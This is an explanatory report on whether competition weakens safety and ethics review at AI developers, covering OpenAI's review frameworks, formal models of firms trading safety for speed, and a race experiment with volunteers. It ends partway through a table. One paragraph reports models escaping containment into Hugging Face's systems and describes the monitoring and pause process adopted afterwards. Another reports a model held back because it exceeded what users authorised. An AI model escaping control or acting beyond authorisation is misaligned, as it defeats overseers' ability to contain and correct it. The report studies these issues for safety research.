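# How competition affects safety and ethics review inside AI developers, large and small

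## What safety and ethics review is, and how competition could weaken it

AI developers check their systems for dangers and ethical problems before releasing them to the public, and many continue afterwards. In safety review, they assess whether a model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Ethics review covers fairness, privacy, consent, effects on users and acceptable uses. Developers also compete for customers, investors and skilled staff, and competitive pressure is the expected loss of some of these to rivals that move faster. There is a good deal of theory about whether this pressure weakens review, and whether it does so differently in large and small companies, but rather less direct evidence.

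Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, security and social impact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, gives the current mainstream version of the argument. It says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is "limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness". This caveat is about the measures,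 but it also matters for the trade-off, because nobody can say how much safety a company gives up by cutting a review short without knowing how much harm the review prevents.

### From research plan to release

A model begins as a research plan. Safety or ethics staff may comment on the plan, but the executives who control the budget normally decide whether it goes ahead. Acting on an objection costs least at this stage, because the company has not yet spent anything on training. An ethics reviewer can ask where the training data will come from and whether the people in it consented, since problems with either are hard to fix later. Askell and colleagues say that responsible development includes being willing to abandon projects that fail to meet a high bar of safety.

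Training comes next and takes weeks or months. In its later phase, developers alternate between adjusting the model and testing it. OpenAI tightened its checks at this stage after an incident in July 2026 in which its models escaped containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives reviewers some power to stop work, at least on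 a single activity.

Pre-release evaluation is the part of review that outsiders know best. Evaluators inside the company, and sometimes outside specialists, test the finished model for dangerous abilities. They also red-team it, attacking it as an adversary would to find its weak points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, combines quick proxy tests for dangerous ability with expert red-teaming and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". A hurried schedule presumably puts the slow expert work at risk.

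The evaluators' findings then go to whoever makes the launch decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group therefore cannot stop a release on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers. But the company wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group may not see every case. No one outside the company routinely checks the decision either. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

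Safety advice can still prevail when competition is intense. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did not stay reliably within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that its successor launched nearly two months later, days before the stock-market debut of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The timing suggests that OpenAI had a reason to hurry, but it does not show that OpenAI shortened any test as a result.

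After release, response teams use automated detection, human reviewers and user reports to watch for misuse and faults. Managers can then restrict, repair or withdraw the model, but the company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Some laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

AI developers also review research papers before publication. Typically, fellow researchers check a paper's accuracy, lawyers and managers look for trade secrets or hazardous details, and a manager approves publication. Competition affects this review more by encouraging secrecy than by rushing it. Bengio and colleagues accept protecting competitive advantage as a legitimate reason for companies to say little about their training data, but note that silence can also hide problematic practices. Both motives can apply when a company reviews a paper about faults in its own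 products.

### Safety review and ethics review

Different teams often do safety review and ethics review, and the teams do not have the same standing. Most safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies for handling dangerous models, concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues found that only a minority cover harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale. Their own report narrowed in the same direction. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2026 edition leaves to others.

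This could make ethics review easier to override than safety review. A safety reviewer can often point to a written threshold that the model has crossed, while an ethics reviewer more often has to interpret a broad principle, which a manager in a hurry can interpret differently. But this is an inference, and many countries already have privacy and discrimination laws, so a company's lawyers may take an ethics objection more seriously than a warning about a harm that has never happened. Companies also don't all divide the two kinds of review in the same way. The chip maker Nvidia requires an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, to approve the risk assessment of any model in its highest risk tier, which covers weapons and cyberattacks as well as discrimination.

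A company can also have ethics bodies that were never meant to change anything. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, follows the legal scholar Elettra Bietti in defining ethics washing as the use of ethical language, principles or structures mainly to appear responsible, without substantially changing conduct. He distinguishes it from ethics suppression, in which review formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Even a company without rivals may use ethics washing to fend off regulation, so an ethics board that exists for show is not in itself evidence that competition has weakened review.

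### What makes a developer large or small

A frontier lab is a developer that trains models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A smaller developer has far less money, staff or computing power, and may train its own models or build on other developers' models. The cost of training explains much of the gap. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues.

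"Size" can refer to revenue, staff, computing power or distance from the leader, and these need not go together. A software company with enormous revenue may have a mediocre model. A startup can obtain a strong model cheaply through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful one, even if it employs no safety specialists. Revenue affects how long a company can afford to delay a release. Staff numbers affect whether it has reviewers who are not also building the product, and computing power limits how many tests they can run.

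Distance from the leader, by contrast, affects the motive to hurry. Askell and colleagues cite economic work on races without a finishing line, in which a front-runner has less incentive to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. A rich laboratory with a narrow lead could therefore be under more pressure than a poor company with a secure niche. Anyone who claims that small firms cut corners has to specify which kind of smallness they think is responsible.

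### What review needs

Review needs time. Evaluators have to design tests, run them and interpret the results. If they find a fault, engineers have to fix it and the tests have to start again. Frimpong uses the term "temporal compression" for development cycles so short that reviewers complete the procedure but the review has little substance.

Review also needs people and computing power that the company could use to build products. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run models wherever the monitoring applies. A fixed number of chips can therefore do about a sixth less work when monitored. Help Net Security reported that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. A rival that skips such measures can use the same chips and engineers to develop its next model.

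Reviewers with enough time and staff still achieve little if they lack authority. They must be able to take an objection to someone who can stop the release, and that person must be willing to stop it. Competition can weaken that willingness even if the organisation chart stays the same. An executive who accepted a recommended delay last year may reject the same recommendation once the delay costs five times as much. Frimpong adds that spreading responsibility across engineering, legal, policy and product teams can leave nobody clearly accountable.

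Finally, review needs rules that bind a company even when they conflict with its commercial interests. A company can rewrite its voluntary rules but not a statute. OpenAI (2026) made roughly this distinction when it introduced its governance framework, which addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice, while the *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Even a firm rule leaves room for judgement. For example, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but OpenAI itself makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

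Competition does not inevitably weaken review. Askell and colleagues list forces that counter it: customers who prefer safe products, damage to reputation, lawsuits, regulation, and the advantages of entering a market second and learning from the pioneer's mistakes. They think the first four are weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also rejects the idea that competition invariably reduces safety. Experts disagree about how these pressures balance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, one participant expected firms to release models even when they knew that outsized harms were probable, as car and chemical makers had done. Another comment pointed to developers' own interest in avoiding an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear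 accident at Three Mile Island and the backlash that would follow. Both comments are predictions rather than reports of observed release decisions.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has planned an eight-week review with eight reviewers, and a rival launches a comparable model at the end of week three. All figures here are invented. Managers had expected each week of delay to cost $2 million in lost sales, but after the rival's launch they expect $10 million. They believe the remaining five weeks of tests have a 2% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cost the company $1 billion and other people $4 billion.

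The remaining tests are worth 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, to the company. The rival's launch raised the cost of finishing them from $10 million to $50 million, so a manager who counts only the company's money now stops, even though the model is as dangerous as it was the week before. Counting other people's losses as well, the tests are worth $100 million, so finishing them is still better for society. If the courts would make the company pay $3 billion of the $5 billion total, the tests would be worth $60 million to it, and the manager would finish them.

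In practice, managers have options besides finishing the tests or stopping them. They can keep the planned launch date and accept the loss. They can hire more reviewers. With forty person-weeks of work left, twenty reviewers could in principle finish in two weeks, but extra staff do not help when one test must wait for engineers to fix a fault found by another. They can release the model to a few vetted customers with its riskiest functions switched off, and continue testing. Or they can drop the slowest tests, rely on monitoring after launch, or redefine the acceptable level of risk so that the tests are no longer necessary. A limited release may preserve most of the protection, unlike dropping the tests. An outsider who sees only an early launch date cannot tell which option the managers chose.

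### Other explanations for a short review

The outsider also cannot tell whether the rival was the reason. The managers may have sincerely believed that the remaining tests would find nothing, which is a view reasonable people can hold, since tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Poor management could also be the reason. A company may book its evaluators too late or never decide who signs the report, even if it has no competitors. A firm may also cut costs without any competitor, since every firm would like to spend less, although one that does so to please investors may be responding to rivals indirectly.

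Better tools are the most awkward alternative explanation for a shorter review, because the shorter review would then be a sign of progress. Automated tests can cover in hours what used to take people weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* linked OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework to scalable testing for faster model updates. If coverage stays the same, the shorter review is no weaker. To blame competition, one has to show that the review would have been longer or stronger if the rival had not acted and the company's tools, budget and beliefs about risk had been the same.

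No single kind of evidence is enough to make that comparison. Formal models can show that rational firms would cut safety under stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe any actual company. Experiments can vary competition while holding everything else fixed, but the players are volunteers or language models rather than executives with a product to sell. Interviews can reveal motives and informal pressure, but they rely on memory and candour. Release records give dates and sometimes the length of testing, but rarely reasons. Written policies record a company's promises but don't show whether it kept them. Case histories can follow one decision closely, but the disputes that become public are probably not typical. Frimpong's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft relies on documents and public reports, and he chose a method for exploring how organisations work rather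 than for isolating causes. People who resigned can describe what they saw from inside, but their accounts carry a selection bias, since colleagues who stayed or left quietly may have seen something different.

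## Formal models of firms that trade safety for speed

In a formal model, researchers can add a rival firm, hold everything else fixed and see how safety changes. The assumptions behind the result are easiest to inspect when the model is small enough to solve by hand.

### An invented race

In a model invented here for illustration, n identical firms race to build a powerful AI system. Each has one unit of effort and puts x into speed and 1 − x into safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed, so a firm twice as fast as its only rival wins two races out of three. If the winner chose speed x, its system causes a disaster with probability x. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and any other outcome is worth 0.

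Call the combined speed of a firm's rivals S. The firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that the win is safe:

x(1 − x) / (x + S)

More speed makes a win more likely but less likely to be safe. The payoff peaks where its derivative is zero, which works out as S − 2xS − x² = 0. Since the firms are identical, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same x and none gains by changing it alone. Then S = (n − 1)x, and substituting this and dividing by x gives

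x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

The risk of disaster equals x, the speed each firm chooses. It is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it never exceeds 50% however many firms enter. With very many firms, one firm's speed hardly changes the total, so each firm maximises x(1 − x), which peaks at one half. A firm with no rivals wins at any speed above zero and can make the risk as small as it likes, so most of the risk comes from adding the second firm.

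The firms would all be better off going slower. Two firms at the equilibrium speed of one third each expect a payoff of 0.33. If both held their speed to 0.1, each would expect 0.45. But if one firm stays at 0.1, the other can raise its payoff to about 0.54 by speeding up to 0.23, so an agreement to stay at 0.1 breaks down unless something enforces it. This is the collective action problem behind Askell and colleagues' warning about underinvestment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes the problem as companies giving up safety while their relative positions stay about the same.

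The trap depends on each firm wanting the win for itself. Suppose instead that a firm values a rival's safe win at v, where its own safe win is worth 1. The same steps then give

x = (n − 1)(1 − v) / [2n − 1 − v(n − 1)]

With two firms and v at one half, the risk falls from 33% to 20%. As v approaches 1, the risk falls towards zero, because a firm that does not care who wins has no reason to hurry. The result is this simple only because the example assumes that delay costs nothing, whereas real firms pay wages and interest while they wait.

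### What rivals want and what they know

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later papers cite. Several teams race to build the first AI, and each can skimp on safety to finish sooner. Whether a disaster follows depends only on the winner's precautions. The danger can increase with more teams or with more enmity, which is roughly how much the teams mind losing to one another. It grows especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

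How large and small developers differ depends partly on whether skill or risk-taking decides the race. If skill decides it, a much stronger team can presumably win without skimping on safety, and a much weaker one will probably lose even if it drops every precaution. If risk-taking decides it, a weak team can get a real chance of winning by being careless.

*Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. A team that discovers it is far ahead can relax, but one that discovers it is level with a rival has more reason to cut corners. Which effect is larger depends on how close the teams are.

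### Whether more rivals mean more danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, competition is most dangerous with two players, and adding more makes everyone more careful. Each player chooses how far to restrain its technology. Less restraint makes the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that hurts all players equally. With more players, loosening the restraints is less likely to change who wins. In the simplest version of the contest, a player that loosens them by 1% raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one rival, but by only 0.16 points against four.

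This gain also shrinks in the invented race, yet risk rises there because only the winner's system can cause a disaster, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A firm with four equal rivals wins one race in five, so its own carelessness can cause a disaster only one time in five. As rivals are added, the expected harm to a firm from its own carelessness therefore shrinks along with the benefit. Polborn instead assumes that every firm puts a product on the market and that the least restrained product can cause a catastrophe for all of them, so the expected harm from carelessness stays large however many rivals there are.

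Polborn's assumption seems closer to today's industry, in which several developers sell powerful models at once. The other assumption suits a race that ends permanently when one firm succeeds. But even under Polborn's assumption, the result is less general than his abstract suggests, because it holds only if the prize is small relative to the catastrophe. If the keenest firm gains more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, restraint is harder to sustain with three firms than with two under his equilibrium condition.

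Two of his other findings hold for any number of players. First, all players end up with the same level of restraint, and the player that most wants to win determines which levels can last. One reckless entrant could therefore undo everyone else's caution if it can compete on equal terms, which few small developers can. Second, if a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, all players drop all restraint, even if each values victory far less than it fears catastrophe.

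*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives with less safety work done, which makes catastrophe more likely.

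In the same model, firms race to achieve AGI even when there are so many of them that the expected payoff is negative. The payoff is positive only below a critical number of firms. In an account published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

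A change to the invented race shows how this can happen. Let a disaster cost every firm 1, whoever causes it. The equilibrium speed becomes (n − 1)/(3n − 1), and each firm expects a payoff of 0.2 with two firms, exactly zero with three and −0.09 with four. A fourth firm that dropped out would still face the 25% risk created by the other three, and would expect −0.25. So it stays in a race that it wishes had never begun. (The published threshold concerns the value of achieving AGI rather than the value of taking part, but the reasoning is similar.)

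In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors. When there are fewer than the critical number, extra money and computing power can leave room for more safety work, and the risk falls, while in a more crowded field the risk rises. So whether a shortage of money makes a developer more dangerous depends on how many rivals it has. This is the closest the model comes to comparing rich and poor developers, but it only describes what happens when all firms become richer or poorer together, not when a rich laboratory faces a poor startup.

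### Racing, pacing and the firm that trails

In the models so far, firms choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and see what the other does. They wrote in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. They asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

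Each firm can pause, race at full speed, or choose any speed in between. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate. No disaster can occur while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can occur at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. Neither firm can affect how fast safety improves, so the model is about the speed of development and includes nothing like a review team.

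The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh condense the danger into an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth. Let safety advance at a rate g, where full speed is 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The cutoffs are then

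(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

In one of their illustrations g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

Racing gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by α − β for every unit of capability gained. Below the lower cutoff, this extra profit outweighs the danger. Both firms would then race even if each could trust the other to slow down, so of the two strategies only racing is an equilibrium. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. If such a firm slows down, it loses the full α for each unit it forgoes, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. Above that cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing still is.

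Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Both prefer pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival intends to keep racing gives up its lead and gains nothing. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, such a leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and even this small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

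Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when firms are more patient. Small developers could be less patient than large ones, because a startup with a year's money left has little reason to care about profits five years away. This difference goes beyond the model, which assumes that both firms discount the future at the same rate.

The model does account for how far a firm is behind the leader. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind always races until it catches up, while the firm in front may stop and wait for it. The leader stops only if the safety threshold is close enough; otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

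In this model, the follower races because its racing does no harm. Only the most advanced system is dangerous, so a firm that is catching up adds no danger. The follower also has a strategic reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival. Its racing therefore does not show that trailing firms are reckless. It is up to the leader to show restraint, and the outcome can be safe even if the follower goes at full speed.

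Whether this result applies to real smaller developers depends on two assumptions. The first is that a trailing firm can move as fast as the leader, which a firm short of computing power cannot do. The second is that the existence of a stronger AI system makes the trailing firm's system harmless. A weaker system with poor safeguards can still help someone commit fraud or break into a network, and release reviews are meant to catch such harms. The formal model therefore supports the claim that trailing firms have a motive to develop quickly, but gives much less support to the claim that they have a motive to test badly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers in a simulated race were given an explicit choice between safe and unsafe development.

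Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where rivals learn of a new capability only after a lag, because AI companies use models internally before releasing them. A firm can then break a pacing arrangement and build a lead before anyone notices. With safety advancing at half of full speed, a lag of six months allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The lag makes no difference at low risk, where pacing fails anyway, or at high risk, where it holds anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, with access to unreleased models, could shorten or remove the lag.

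### A scenario with numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and restraint. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Each lab devotes 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three, but a lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

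The racing labs spend 50% on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is about 6%.

| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
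| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

These figures are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and he describes them as judgements. The 50% share is also an input, because he adjusted the strength of the contest for the prize until racing labs would choose it. The model adds a comparison with other arrangements, which depends heavily on the starting risk. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The common rule is also close to a halt, since it leaves almost nothing for capability research. Companies would perhaps be more likely to agree to the version with a maximum delay of a year, but it leaves the risk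 near one half.

The gap arises from what each lab counts. Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.0025, just enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing lab demands about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, an extra 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. Nearly all the rest, 0.075, comes from the fear of losing the prize. That figure is the amount of rivalry needed to explain a 50% research share, and Gan derived it by fitting the model rather than by observation.

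More safety work does not solve the problem in this model, because the labs partly offset it. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their capability research to fill the remaining 75% of computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would be 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. He applies the same lesson to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If he is right, a company could expand its review department and still take more risk.

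A single careful lab achieves only about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

### Letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a situation in which competition can delay a release. Its model is also the closest of these to pre-release evaluation. A firm with a new AI system can release it now, or test it first and release it in the next period. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. Releasing the system reveals whether it is safe, and if it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it.

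In a hypothetical example, a firm without rivals has a system with a 30% chance of being unsafe. An accident would cost the firm three times one period's profit, and both periods count equally. Releasing at once is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 times one period's profit. Testing first with a test that catches 90% of unsafe systems is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.61, so the firm waits. If the test catches only half of them, waiting is worth 0.25, so the firm releases at once. Poor tests can therefore lead a firm to release too early even without competition.

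In a model by Choi and colleagues, two firms compete and the one that enters first keeps more than half of the market, which gives each a reason to release early. If tests are perfect, nobody learns anything from an early release, and the firms would make more money together by waiting, but both may still release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows. It also becomes more likely as the two technologies become more alike, because a firm whose own system is safe then has more reason to expect that its rival's is safe too. In some cases neither firm would release early alone, but each does so for fear of missing out.

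Competition can also delay release, because a firm can learn from its rival's accident. When the technologies are alike and tests are weak, each firm would prefer that the other release first and reveal whether systems of this kind are safe. Whether firms race or wait depends partly on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. When that chance is low, competition leads to a race to the bottom. As it rises, each firm waits for its rival to release first, and when it is high enough, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

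Choi and colleagues call the waiting "insufficient entry", judging it by the firms' joint profits. But early release tests the product on the public, and the firms pay for only part of the damage. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to release in the first period, so the delay that costs the firms money may well protect everyone else.

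The two firms in this model are the same size, so it does not show that small developers wait while large ones rush. A small developer whose product rests on the same underlying model as a large competitor's arguably has the most to learn by waiting, because its risks are nearly identical. But similarity also strengthens the race to the bottom, so it gives the small developer reasons both to wait and to rush. Askell and colleagues point out that a second entrant can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, but this holds only if the pioneer does not take the whole market.

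### Where the models conflict, and what nobody has measured

The models have conflicting implications for a company that wants to slow down. In the Harris School's account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too, and all may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond only weakly. Gan's analysis suggests why the two models might differ. Starting from an even race, rivals slow down after one lab's small step back only if the prize is large compared with what each surviving lab keeps anyway. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it must exceed three times that amount, and with five, fifteen times. If the prize is smaller than that, rivals speed up, so a careful company may lead its rival to slow down in an industry with two leaders but cause rivals to speed up in one with five.

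Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find it helpful, probably because their models differ in the timing of decisions. A firm that chooses its precautions once can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much to skimp, whereas a firm that keeps adjusting them can use it to catch a rival breaking a truce. AI developers do keep adjusting, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but some choices, such as starting a very large training run, are hard to reverse.

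The models also differ on whether great danger makes firms stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect. It enters every player's payoff whoever deploys first, so it cancels out of each player's decision about timing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it does not cancel, because a leader that slows down lowers the danger it faces. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, shows how much this depends on the model's assumptions. There a firm that stops cannot start again. At high risk each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does, and when they cannot observe each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

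Evidence could settle some of these disputes, but these papers assume or fit the most important numbers. None of them measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's chance of commercial success, or how much danger an extra month of safety work removes. Gan's fitted value implies that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but the real figure might be far lower in a market where customers switch easily. If extra safety work achieved nothing, slowing down would only add to the risk in Gan's model, because the labs would spend longer with dangerous systems.

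The probability of catastrophe is a matter of opinion. Gan cites judgements of 75% and 25% alongside surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, though these do not all refer to the same event. The differences matter because, if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no amount of rivalry in his model makes labs choose the 50% research share he assumes. Nobody has established whether today's industry is above or below the critical number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, so we also don't know whether better-funded developers would be safer or more dangerous.

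For ethics review, the most important missing number is the share of the harm that the company itself bears. Most of these models assume a disaster that ruins the firms along with everyone else, which gives even a selfish executive a reason to be careful. A biased hiring tool or a privacy breach does not ruin the company responsible in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Choi and colleagues allow a firm's liability to be smaller than the damage it causes, but they leave both amounts as unspecified variables. If the liability for a given ethical harm is close to zero, a firm in their model would release early even without a rival.

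## Experiments that put people and language models in a simulated race

Firms in formal models choose their best response to a rival, which people often fail to do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had volunteers play rival companies in a game adapted from evolutionary models of AI races. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished.

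### The game

Software matched the volunteers in pairs. In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each choice also earned a few experimental units, worth two pence each:

| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

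Suppose two invented players, Ana and Ben, are in the 60% group and their race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's steps | Ben's steps | Ana's units | Ben's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

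Ana wins by half a step and stands to collect 108.4 units. She chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so she has a 36% chance of losing it all, and her expected earnings are about 69 units. If she had chosen Safe in round five, she would have tied with Ben, and her expected earnings would have been only 43. Ben earns just 6.6 units, or 13 pence, because nearly all the money is in the prize.

Each player is individually tempted to choose Unsafe, but at the two higher risk levels both do better if both choose Safe. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

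### The predictions that failed

Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, even though two players who always chose it would earn four times as much in the 60% group as in the 90% group.

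The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first volunteers behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people do respond when the risk is low enough. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the reported averages are clear.) However, the 10% group played after the other two had finished, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age and sex, the difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant.

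### Copying a rival and falling behind

The findings behind the paper's title are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Such searches turn up more chance patterns than planned tests do, so the results need repeating with new players. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The rival's last move was the better predictor. In the fullest regression, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.61). For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that corresponds to choosing it about 65% of the time. In the type of regression that Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of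 the larger figure may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs rather than from replies to the last move. Domingos and Han treat the results as associations, since each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

There is less support for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead went with odds of playing Unsafe that were about a quarter lower. This result is barely significant in the regression that accounts for a player's first move (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in the one that leaves the first move out (p = 0.113). It also depends on what the players had just done. The coefficients of the first regression imply the following:

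| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
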